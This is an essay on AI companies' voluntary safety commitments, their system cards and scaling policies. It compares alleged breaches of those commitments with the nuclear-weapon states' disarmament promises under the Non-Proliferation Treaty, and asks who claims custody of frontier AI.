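# Broken AI safety promises and the credibility of those who hold frontier AI

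## Custodians, promises and the argument to be tested

A custodian is an actor that holds a dangerous technology and claims to be fit to hold it when others cannot or should not. Its custodial credibility is the degree to which others believe it will keep its promises about that technology. States with nuclear weapons have claimed to be fit custodians for decades. Similar claims have since emerged about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models have made public promises about testing, reporting and restraint, and critics accuse several of them of breaking those promises. It is not obvious who should bear the consequences, because the companies made the promises but the party claiming custody is often a state or someone speaking for one.

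### Special responsibilities

International law treats all states as equals, although a handful are far stronger than the rest. Scholars of international relations use the term "special responsibilities" for one way of managing this mismatch, in which only some states have certain duties, and those duties serve to justify their unequal rights. Weaker states accept the inequality and get something in return.

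Hedley Bull, who taught at Oxford until his death in 1985, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He argued that states can form a society, with common interests and rules, even without a government above them. As Hoffmann explained in *Hedley Bull and his contribution to international relations* (1986), Bull treated the great powers as a club within that society, with special rights and duties. According to an essay on the website E-International Relations, Bull expected the club's members to manage their relations with one another, especially by preserving the balance of power, and to use their superior power over the rest of the society. The essay objects that this second role is hard to distinguish from ordinary domination by the strong.

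The usual answer is consent. Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues (2012), in *Nuclear proliferation*, a chapter of their book *Special Responsibilities*, argue that powerful states need the states they address to recognise such responsibilities, and cannot simply announce them for themselves. Their case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which some members keep nuclear weapons and the others give up the right to acquire them. Politicians also speak of such responsibilities. The book's *Introduction* (2012) quotes Barack Obama, who in China in 2009 welcomed a role for that country in which "a growing economy is joined by growing responsibilities".

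To be a great power in the full sense, a state needs recognition from other states as well as strength. Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany had strong armies, but other states did not fully regard them as great powers because both rejected the basic principles of the international order. *Towards a Genealogy of Great Powers and Responsibility* (Friedmann, 2014) takes these examples from Bull.

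Bull later judged, in "The Great Irresponsibles?" (1980), that the United States and the Soviet Union were ill suited to the role. In Hoffmann's summary of his reasons, both countries depended too little on the world economy, were wrapped up in their domestic affairs, and instinctively believed that good intentions cancel the menace of superior power. These reasons had little to do with any particular broken promise. Hoffmann says neither country could now claim the position of "trustees for mankind", a term very close to custodian. A custodian can therefore lose standing without breaking its word, and anyone who blames a loss of trust on broken promises has to rule out these other causes.

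Realist scholars explain world politics mainly by power and self-interest. One of them, Stephen Walt, thinks the concept of special responsibilities explains less than it seems to. In a review of *Special Responsibilities* (2013), he asks whether Washington and Moscow cut their nuclear arsenals because they accepted a duty or because cuts saved money and steadied relations between them. On this view, material capability is still the main factor in who gets a special role. Walt also complains, fairly, that the book contains no hypotheses and no "if–then" statements. "If a custodian breaks its promises, others stop accepting it" is such a statement, and the theory of special responsibilities makes it plausible but doesn't supply the evidence.

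Bukovansky and colleagues would assign special responsibilities to any actor, state or not, that is able to help the people most exposed to a global risk. They also looked at global finance, where private firms hold much of the power and, in Walt's summary, it is no longer clear that any single actor is responsible. Frontier AI resembles finance more than nuclear weapons in that respect, since private companies build the models.

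### System cards, scaling policies and outside tests

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the safety report that a company publishes with a model. It describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. For most outsiders, it is the only detailed account of what the company found before release.

A scaling policy is more general. It is a company's published rules tying stronger safeguards, or a halt, to dangerous capabilities in its models. Most of these policies use thresholds. The company names a capability in advance, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, and tests its new models for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has promised to delay release, or even further development, until it has matching safeguards. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of discussions around the 2025 AI summit in Paris, developers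 often set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, for cybersecurity and for models that act autonomously. Several participants had trouble translating between thresholds that describe what a model can do and thresholds that describe how much risk it poses. That makes it hard for an outsider to hold one company to another's standard.

Outside tests are a separate check. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, examines models before release. The company gives the institute's staff access to a model, and they try to get dangerous help from it, in biology or hacking for instance, and to get round its safeguards. They then tell the company what they found. Companies take part voluntarily, and the institute cannot demand a model or forbid a release.

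At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems for testing of this kind. By late April 2024 three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly relayed in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### What the companies promised, and to whom

*Unpacking the politics of great power responsibility*, a study of China's place in the international order, breaks responsibility down into four questions: by whom, to whom, for what, and why. These are good questions to ask about an AI company's promises, and the first two get less attention than they should.

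On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven American companies. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists the companies as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The full text of the commitments is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised that their own staff and outsiders would red-team their models, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave or show dangerous abilities. The companies were to look closely at biological, chemical and radiological risks, at hacking, and at a model's ability to copy itself.

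They also promised the government that they would publish a report, in effect a system card, for every significant new public release within the scope of the commitments. Each report should include the safety evaluations (of dangerous capabilities, as far as the company can responsibly disclose them), the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

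The promise leaves several gaps. It covers only models that are more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, and the text gives mid-2023 examples of that frontier, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore argue that a model that only matches its best rival is not covered. The text sets no deadline for the report, although a report that arrives months late does a poor job of its stated purpose, which is to help users understand the systems they use. PBS noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* that the commitments also did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The text is firmer about duration. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues comes into force, and nothing in the wording ties the commitments to the president who obtained them.

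The G7 followed with a voluntary code of conduct in October 2023. Google was among the companies that agreed to comply with the code, which also includes public reporting of capabilities and limitations (Nolan and Kahn, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025).

The UK government announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, also known as the Seoul commitments, on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened (*Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Sixteen companies signed at the start, including Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and others joined later. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had made promises to their own government in 2023, signed these commitments at the request of the British and South Korean governments.

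AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, has the full text, of which three parts matter most. First, each company promised to define the threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to check how close its models come to it. The governments of the countries where the companies have their headquarters were to have a say in the thresholds "as appropriate". Second, each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. Third, each promised to publish a safety framework covering all of this before the next summit, in France. The signatories therefore promised to have a scaling policy, which itself contains further promises.

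The signatories reaffirmed the practice of publicly reporting each model's capabilities and limitations. They also promised to tell the public how they carry out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. They should still share those details with trusted actors, including their home governments.

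The companies promised to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and other external actors take part in assessing the risks of their models. The words "if at all" make this promise easy to keep, because a company with no outside testers can comply by saying so. Only a company that gives no explanation breaks the promise.

The scope is wider than in the White House text, because frontier AI includes models that match the most advanced ones as well as models that exceed them. But the signatories' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve, provided the signatories tell the public and give reasons. Paragraph IV contains the promise to halt in the extreme case, so, read literally, the text lets a company change even that promise if it explains why. It fixes only three outcomes, which are so general that a breach would be difficult to identify: managing risk effectively,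 being accountable and being appropriately transparent.

At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). Their promise was weaker than the companies', because it committed them only to work on the thresholds.

### The argument in five premises

Put the theory of special responsibilities next to these promises and an argument suggests itself:

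1. An actor presents itself as fit to hold a dangerous technology.
2. Others accept this, partly because of its promises.
3. Someone breaks the promises.
4. The breach is the custodian's own.
5. Others therefore withdraw their acceptance.

The last line is a separate claim about how people and governments behave, and it can be false even when everything above it is true. The word "partly" in the second premise also matters. A government may tolerate another country's lead in AI simply because it cannot build comparable models itself. In that case the promises contributed little to its acceptance, and breaking them will do little to reduce it.

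To judge whether anyone has broken a promise, we need to distinguish a breach from a revision. A breach is conduct that contradicts a promise while the promise is in force. A revision is a change to the promise, made before the conduct it would have forbidden. A company that promises a safety report with each release and then releases a model without one commits a breach. If it deletes the promise in March and releases the model in April, it has made a revision. Observers may trust the company no more after a revision than after a breach, but they have learned that its promises do not last, which is a different fault from not keeping them.

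The fourth premise is easy to establish for nuclear weapons, because the state that made the promise also holds the weapons, but it is the hard premise for AI. If the custodian is Google, a missing Google report is the custodian's own breach. If the custodian is the United States, the critic must rely on attribution, which means treating an act by a person or company as the act of a state. Washington can reply with deflection, moving the blame to the company. Both sides can cite the White House text, because the commitments in it belong to the companies, but the administration presented them as a first step towards binding obligations that government would develop and enforce.

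Custodial credibility is easy to confuse with technical competence. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a system card, but told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release. Someone could believe this, and think Google's engineers the best in the world, and still conclude that the company's promises to publish were worth little.

The credibility of threats is a different kind of credibility, the belief that an actor will do the harm it threatens. Deterrence depends on it. The United States and the Soviet Union each had about 10,000 strategic nuclear warheads by the mid-1980s, on Hoffmann's figures. A government could fully believe their threats of retaliation and still share Bull's view that neither was fit to act as a trustee for anyone else.

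Other governments that no longer accept a custodian might stop deferring to it, insist on inspecting what it holds, or build the technology themselves. Bull thought something like the last of these was happening with nuclear weapons, and blamed the superpowers' constant escalation of their arms race for encouraging other states to acquire them. But governments may also carry on as before. Friedmann disputes the neat link between responsibility and great-power status in the standard view, which holds that a power that flouts the norms of its role loses standing and with it some of its power. In 2007 and 2008 the European Union invited China to help manage African development, even though China was an irresponsible power by the EU's own liberal standards. China's influence in Africa had been growing quickly since about 2000, and the EU had to take it into account. Governments might likewise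 keep including a company or country with the best AI models in their plans long after they had stopped believing its promises.

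## How nuclear-weapon states came to be accused of breaking their word

The Non-Proliferation Treaty provides the longest record of a custodian's promise and of other countries' complaints about it. Nobody disputes who is responsible for keeping that promise, so critics can focus on whether the nuclear-weapon states broke it and what they have lost as a result.

### The bargain of 1968

Governments signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and it came into force in 1970. It now has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could join as nuclear-weapon states, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union (later replaced by Russia), Britain, France and China. All other countries had to join as non-nuclear-weapon states. India, Israel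 and Pakistan never joined and have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined but announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

Non-nuclear members gave up the right to make or acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nobody diverts material from civilian reactors to weapons. In return, they received a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states promised not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone else and to negotiate about getting rid of their own.

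The promise to negotiate, in Article VI, is loosely worded. Each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. "At an early date" applies to the arms race and not to disarmament. The duty falls on every member, although in practice governments treat it as a duty of the nuclear-weapon states, as Considine and Souter (2021) explain in *State Responsibilities and International Nuclear Politics*. A government can also negotiate for decades without agreeing to anything, and inspectors can't verify its good faith the way they can count the fuel rods at a reactor in Japan or Brazil.

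The superpowers would have preferred to make no such promise. According to the political scientist Scott Sagan, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted to link the treaty to other disarmament talks, because they wanted a simpler agreement that the failure of those talks could not damage.

### How the promise became more exact

The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The non-nuclear states thereby gave up a useful threat, which was to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear-weapon states did nothing about disarmament. The arms-control analyst Kingston Reif (2013) finds it hard to believe that they would have agreed to this if the nuclear-weapon states had denied any duty to disarm, which is a reasonable inference about their motives. Many non-nuclear states have since said that indefinite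 extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The 1995 conference also adopted a resolution, sponsored by the United States, Russia and Britain, on making the Middle East a zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

A year later the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Its judges disagreed about whether using the weapons could ever be lawful, but they agreed unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. Advisory opinions aren't binding, but this one undercut the view that endless talks would satisfy Article VI. Governments still cite it. *The Nuclear Responsibilities Primer* (Spilman, Cervasio and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 statement in which Malaysia relied on the court's unanimity and said that the nuclear-weapon states had a special responsibility to take the lead.

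The most detailed version of the disarmament pledge came in 2000, when the review conference approved thirteen "practical steps" towards carrying out Article VI. They include an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals completely, and support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, a policy brief by the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, treats the steps as a checklist that both sides have already agreed to. When he wrote it in 2013, governments had acted on some steps but had made incomplete or no progress on others.

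The test ban shows how much difference a specific text makes. The United States has signed the ban but never ratified it. Russia ratified it, then revoked its ratification in 2023. Because Russia did this openly, the revocation could be called a revision if judged by the test-ban treaty alone. But Russia had also approved the steps of 2000, which nobody had repealed, and by that standard the revocation looks like a breach. Finland told other members in 2025 that this was not how a responsible nuclear power behaves.

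### How governments word the charge

The Finnish remark comes from Dee's *Nuclear responsibilities and the NPT* (2025), one of two studies of such language published by BASIC, a London think tank. The other is the primer by Spilman and colleagues, who collected all publicly available statements from the treaty's main meetings between 2000 and 2023 and coded every use of "responsible", "responsibility" and "responsibilities". They found that governments use these words to blame someone for an act, to describe a duty, to claim or deny that a state is a responsible one, and to describe how someone does something.

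Dee applied the same scheme to a single preparatory meeting, held in New York from 28 April to 9 May 2025. She attended the sessions and searched the speeches, working papers and national reports, adding "irresponsible" to the list of words. She found 330 mentions.

Nuclear-weapon states commonly claim to be fit custodians. France called itself a responsible and even "exemplary" nuclear-weapon state. China called itself a responsible country, and Britain called Russia an irresponsible nuclear-weapon state. Non-nuclear states spoke more often of duties, which they assigned to several groups of countries.

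| Group | Duties that other members assigned to it at the 2025 meeting |
|---|---|
| The five nuclear-weapon states | Disarm, prevent nuclear war, report on arsenals and doctrines, address the harm from past nuclear tests |
| United States and Russia | Make the deepest cuts, because they have the largest arsenals |
| United States, Russia and Britain | Carry out the 1995 resolution on the Middle East |
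| Nine states outside the test ban, including the United States, Russia and China | Ratify it |
| Countries that host or rely on an ally's nuclear weapons | Be open about the arrangements and reduce nuclear risks |

Nigeria made the simplest version of the complaint, saying that the non-nuclear states had faithfully done their part and that the IAEA had verified this.

The nuclear-weapon states also used this language against one another. The United States said that it was committed to responsible behaviour but some of the others were not, and called on China to be more open about its arsenal. China accused the United States of evading its responsibility for disarmament by investing in new weapons.

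The word "irresponsible" appeared 34 times, almost always about Russia's nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine. Article VI does not cover threats. Governments at this meeting mostly described the failure to disarm less harshly, as a duty still unmet. However, Dee's search for forms of "responsible" misses accusations worded differently, such as those of violations or bad faith.

Dee thinks the mutual blame does harm. One diplomat she interviewed called nuclear responsibilities "our greatest bugbear" because the term deepens division. She recommends that governments spend less time arguing over who is irresponsible and more time working out what each side's responsibilities are. She prepared the paper for a workshop hosted by Britain's foreign ministry, and the advice would suit Britain, one of the five states accused. A non-nuclear state with no other means of pressure might reasonably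 prefer to keep complaining.

### Three conferences without agreement

Members review the treaty about every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus, so a single member can block it. The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without a document. This was the first time three in a row had failed, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026).

Each of these conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, as Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, so their failure does not prove that non-nuclear states have lost patience with broken promises. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone. Both times, one of the accused states prevented a document. Still,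 the 2015 dispute was partly about a broken promise, since the zone goes back to the 1995 resolution. Arab governments still complain about it. At Dee's 2025 meeting, the United Arab Emirates said that some members had not put any pressure on Israel.

The 2026 conference ran from 27 April to 22 May in New York, soon after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the main obstacle was a sentence in the final draft saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told them that the American delegation insisted on it. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the draft forward for adoption. The United States then proposed adopting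 only the part about improving the review process, but Russia and China opposed that.

The dispute over Iran drew attention away from cuts to the text on disarmament. Viet's draft shrank from 13 pages to eight. It lost the formula about indefinite possession, the criticism of states that modernise or expand their arsenals, and the references to the urgency of disarmament, to no first use and to a successor for New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments while criticising one another in public. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), they also removed mild requests for more transparency. The remaining text called for "constructive dialogue" that could help future arms control. The other members did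 manage to keep the language supporting the test ban, despite American objections.

This looks like an attempted revision, because the five nuclear-weapon states tried to weaken the wording of their promise. They needed everyone's agreement and didn't get it, so no new text was adopted and the older promises stand. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that even the weak final draft would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, told reporters that the legal obligations remained. She also warned the nuclear-weapon states that if they did not act on Article VI, it was wrong to assume others would keep their non-proliferation duties.

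Some of the accusations were blunt. Iran's representative called the refusal of the United States, Britain, France and their allies to eliminate their arsenals a "manifest violation" of their obligations. But the charge was easy to dismiss because the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its own inspection agreement. A group made up of Ireland, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa had a better claim to be heard and spoke far more gently. It said it would have expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states, given how much many others had shown.

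The accused states mostly blamed each other. New START had expired on 5 February, and the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* records that President Trump declined a Russian offer to respect its limits for another year. At the conference, the American delegation focused on China's growing arsenal and on its allegation that China had held a secret nuclear test in 2020. China's representative, Sun Xiaobo, replied that a "certain country" wanted multilateral talks to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others. All these states had made the same promise, but deflecting blame was fairly effective because each could point to something real.

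None of the five nuclear-weapon states seems to have faced serious consequences so far. In June Russia's foreign ministry said it did not regard the missing document as a tragedy, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026).

### The ban treaty

The most organised response to the broken promise came outside the review conferences. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids anyone to develop, possess or use nuclear weapons. *The Road to Prohibition* (Egeland, 2017) describes seasoned diplomats cheering and jumping up and down behind their desks. The ban came partly from frustration. Considine and Souter trace it to a group of states and campaigners who had given up on the gradual disarmament promised under the older treaty and wanted to stigmatise anyone's possession of nuclear weapons.

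Egeland calls the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons a "legal negation of nuclear hierarchy". The older Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their weapons for an unspecified period, while the ban makes no such exception. Its supporters no longer accept that anyone may hold nuclear weapons as a custodian for the rest of the world.

The ban's supporters still keep their own side of the bargain, however, and a state that joins the ban promises for a second time not to have nuclear weapons. They no longer approve of the nuclear-armed states' position, but they still show the restraint those states most wanted from them. The nuclear-armed states and most of their allies boycotted the negotiations, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. The ban has therefore weakened these states' legitimacy somewhat but has not led them to give up any weapons.

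Egeland's history suggests that protest can help the existing order. He finds three periods (1975–1978, 1991–1999 and 2013–2017) in which a crisis of legitimacy produced new disarmament forums or agreements. After the first two, non-nuclear states had won a larger role and some new promises, and the order became stable again but was still unequal. He thought the ban might break this cycle. Nine years later, the five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons, and the other members still come to the conferences.

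### The reply, and a deeper objection

The nuclear-weapon states have a serious answer to the charge. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 now, almost entirely through American and Russian cuts. American officials have cited these cuts as evidence that their country complies with Article VI. The article sets no date for disarmament, and it requires negotiations, which Washington and Moscow held for decades. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that during the 2026 conference some nuclear-weapon states wanted the text to acknowledge geopolitical tensions as a reason for slow progress.

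Non-nuclear states tend not to accept the warhead cuts as an answer. Knopf explains that they pay less attention to the number of warheads than to policies that reveal whether a state means to keep nuclear weapons for good. A government can retire thousands of obsolete warheads and still order new submarines to carry the rest for another forty years. The cuts may also have had more to do with money than with duty, as Walt suspects. Pointing to them was a stronger reply fifteen years ago than it is today. Chatham House notes that the two largest arsenals are without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years, that China's build-up is accelerating and that France has announced an expansion.

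After the vote on the ban treaty, the United States, Britain and France instead appealed to a "common responsibility" to protect the system of collective security, which they said the ban would undermine. On this view, states with nuclear weapons provide deterrence as a service to others, and the states trying to abolish it are irresponsible.

Considine and Souter set out several reasons why no state can be a responsible holder of nuclear weapons, however well it behaves. Any state can have an accident or miscalculate, and past crises ended safely partly through luck. Deterrence also works by threatening to kill civilians who have not consented to the risk. Their own argument draws on republican political theory, in which a person is free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them, so a slave is unfree even if the master never interferes. They argue that nuclear-armed states likewise dominate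 the world's population even if they never use the weapons, because a few leaders could choose to use them at any time.

Critics have also questioned which states get to count as responsible. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson wrote in 1999 of "nuclear orientalism", the assumption that Western states can be trusted with nuclear weapons while poorer, non-Western ones are too irrational or unstable. Considine and Souter group his work with other critiques of the idea that some states are naturally reasonable. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, also rejected ranking states as more or less responsible, but he reached a very different conclusion, that any state with nuclear weapons has strong reasons to be careful with them.

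If these critics are right, the first premise, the claim to be fit, is already flawed, and a broken promise is only a further offence. Considine and Souter also show how talk of responsible custody can get in the way of keeping the promise in Article VI. They quote William Walker, who coined the term "responsible nuclear sovereignty" and worried that it might become an excuse. He compared states that manage their arsenals carefully to alcoholics who avoid giving up drink by insisting they have it under control.

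India's experience suggests that a state can be accepted as a responsible holder of nuclear weapons without making the promise. India has never joined the treaty, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. But in 2005 President George W. Bush declared it a responsible nuclear state as part of an agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation.

### Whether the breach costs anything

Many diplomats believe that if nuclear-weapon states don't disarm, other states will stop helping to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Disarmament, Nonproliferation, and the "Credibility Thesis"* (2009), Christopher Ford, a former American official, calls this belief the "credibility thesis" and disputes it. Scholars usually call it the linkage hypothesis.

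The treaty seems to have survived its broken promise well, but this does not prove that the breach was harmless, because other causes helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Scheinman (2021) recalls predictions from the 1960s that 20 to 25 states could soon have nuclear weapons. The actual number is nine, about the same as thirty years ago. He attributes this to several causes, including a widely supported norm, cooperation between the major powers and American security guarantees. Bell (2023) puts particular weight on American power, which changed the incentives of states that were thinking about acquiring the bomb.

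Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, reviewed the arguments on both sides without testing them on new data. He sorted the ways a failure to disarm could affect other states under five headings: security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. The holders' weapons could directly prompt another state to build its own. There could also be an indirect effect if other states resent the broken bargain and refuse to help enforce the rules, which makes it easier for a third country to cheat. Knopf also considered whether disarmament could make proliferation worse, because allies who lose confidence in American protection might want weapons of their own.

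Knopf concluded that no single argument holds everywhere. Critics of linkage often say that states seek nuclear weapons because of regional rivals, not the superpowers. That may be true of many countries, but sometimes the regional rival is itself a nuclear-weapon state. Indian elites, for example, have often justified their country's bomb by pointing to China's. Knopf reasoned that if "no linkage" is true only in some cases, then some linkage probably exists in others.

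Knopf found fairness the most persuasive reason to link disarmament with nonproliferation. Nuclear-weapon states keep asking the others to accept new burdens, such as stricter inspections, but have not finished their own part of the original deal. Research in psychology shows that people react strongly to such unequal treatment. A government might therefore refuse to cooperate even though it does not want more states to have nuclear weapons. Knopf expected progress on disarmament to help, but only modestly.

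However, Kroenig's statistical study *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation* (2016) found no evidence that the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 was related to whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether states gave sensitive nuclear help to countries without the bomb, or how governments voted on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council. The result held when he measured American weapons in other ways and when he looked at parts of the data separately. He argued that American nuclear posture explains little or nothing about these outcomes once security, economic and political factors are taken into account.

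This is good evidence against a simple version of the thesis, in which a smaller American arsenal leads directly to less proliferation. It is weaker evidence about broken promises, because the size of an arsenal is a poor measure of whether a state is keeping its word, as Knopf's account of what non-nuclear states care about shows. The treaty came into force only in 1970, so there was no Article VI to breach during the first 25 years of Kroenig's data. Fewer than a dozen states have ever acquired nuclear weapons, which leaves few cases in which even a real effect could appear. The Security Council votes he studies are relevant to Knopf's indirect route, but only fifteen states sit on the council at a time, and the five accused are always among them. Much of the resentment Knopf describes would appear instead in refusals to accept stricter inspections or in the vote for the ban treaty.

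The United States tried to improve its record in 2009, when President Obama committed it to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. In 2013 Ford wrote in *The Incoherence of "Disarmament versus Nonproliferation"*, on his site, the New Paradigms Forum, that he could find only one plausible benefit, a better "atmosphere" at treaty meetings. He saw no improvement in what other governments did, and noted that the Non-Aligned Movement had just unanimously endorsed Iran's interpretation of the treaty. A few years is a short time to repair a forty-year grievance, and Obama's promise was mostly unfulfilled. But the episode should discourage anyone who expects a custodian to regain cooperation quickly by renewing its promises.

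This evidence supports a weak form of the fifth premise. Other states have withdrawn approval, and some probably cooperate less than they otherwise would, but they have not left the treaty in large numbers or built weapons in protest. This may be because they still want what the treaty gives them, above all neighbours without nuclear weapons. Anne Harrington suggests another explanation in *The Strategy of Non-proliferation*. She compares the pledge to disarm with America's Cold War threat to fight a nuclear war for its allies, which was also hard to believe and which Washington worked constantly to keep credible. A doubtful promise may stay useful for a long time if the state that made it keeps renewing it.

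### What makes the charge stick

No court or penalty has ever backed the charge that the nuclear-weapon states broke their word, yet after half a century they still have to answer it. Four features of the Non-Proliferation Treaty make this possible.

1. **A named promisor.** Everyone knows which five states made the promise, and they are the same states that hold the weapons. They can argue about which of them is most at fault, as China and the United States did in 2026, but none can say that the promise belonged to someone else.

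2. **A promise given in exchange for restraint.** Non-nuclear states gave up something valuable, and inspectors can confirm that they have kept their word. Their complaint is that the other side has not paid for what it received. An onlooker who has given up nothing can also complain, but has a weaker claim to be owed anything.

3. **An agreed text.** Article VI alone would be a poor basis for an accusation, because a determined lawyer can read it as a duty to talk. The thirteen steps of 2000 are much better. The accused approved them, and some are specific enough for anyone to check, such as whether a state has ratified the test ban.

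4. **A regular forum for complaint.** The nuclear-weapon states have to sit in a room with their accusers every few years and negotiate over the wording of their duties. When they take out a sentence, diplomats and journalists can compare the drafts and see what has gone. The next preparatory meeting is due in 2028 and the next full conference in 2031.

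## Who claims to be the custodian of frontier AI

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines which countries count as nuclear-weapon states. No treaty does this for frontier models, so testing the first premise, that an actor presents itself as fit to hold a dangerous technology, requires looking at what the possible custodians say and do. The three candidates are the companies that build the models; the United States, where most of the leading companies are based; and China, home to their main foreign competitors.

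An actor that claims stewardship of frontier AI says it holds the technology for the benefit of others, who can then complain if it does so badly. The same actor can also claim leadership, but this means saying only that it is ahead and intends to stay there, which promises nothing to outsiders.

### The companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both explicitly claim stewardship. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Trustees owe a fiduciary duty to the people whose property they manage, so OpenAI was claiming almost exactly the role of "trustees for mankind" that Hoffmann thought the superpowers had forfeited. Anthropic says its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

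The companies also act as custodians when they decide who may use a model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice back to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to give people time to study the effects. Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security holes in software. It gave the model only to a chosen group of companies and agencies, known as Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, thought Mythos serious enough to deserve every finance minister's attention.

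The first premise requires only that an actor make the claim, whatever its motive. Some people saw the restricted release as a publicity stunt, and RUSI notes that warnings about a model's dangers can also raise investors' expectations, but a company can profit from a claim that it sincerely believes. The companies' claim is weaker on consent, because nobody outside OpenAI appointed it as humanity's trustee and a private company chose the members of Project Glasswing.

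### China

China's government has mostly argued that nobody should have special custody of AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, says that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. China is claiming to speak for countries that those leading in AI might leave out.

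Many Chinese companies release their models with open weights, so anyone can download a model's internal parameters and run it independently. The developer can't then take the model back or choose who uses it, so it can't act as the model's custodian. China also gains from open release. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. Other governments could call open release reckless or self-interested, but they would struggle to call it a betrayal of trust unless the company had made promises of its own, as Zhipu did in Seoul.

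### America's claim to lead

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It tells agencies to assess frontier models for national security risks, but its international chapter is mainly about selling American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A would-be custodian might also reject a rival authority, but the plan offers allies American products and says little about what the United States owes them for being ahead.

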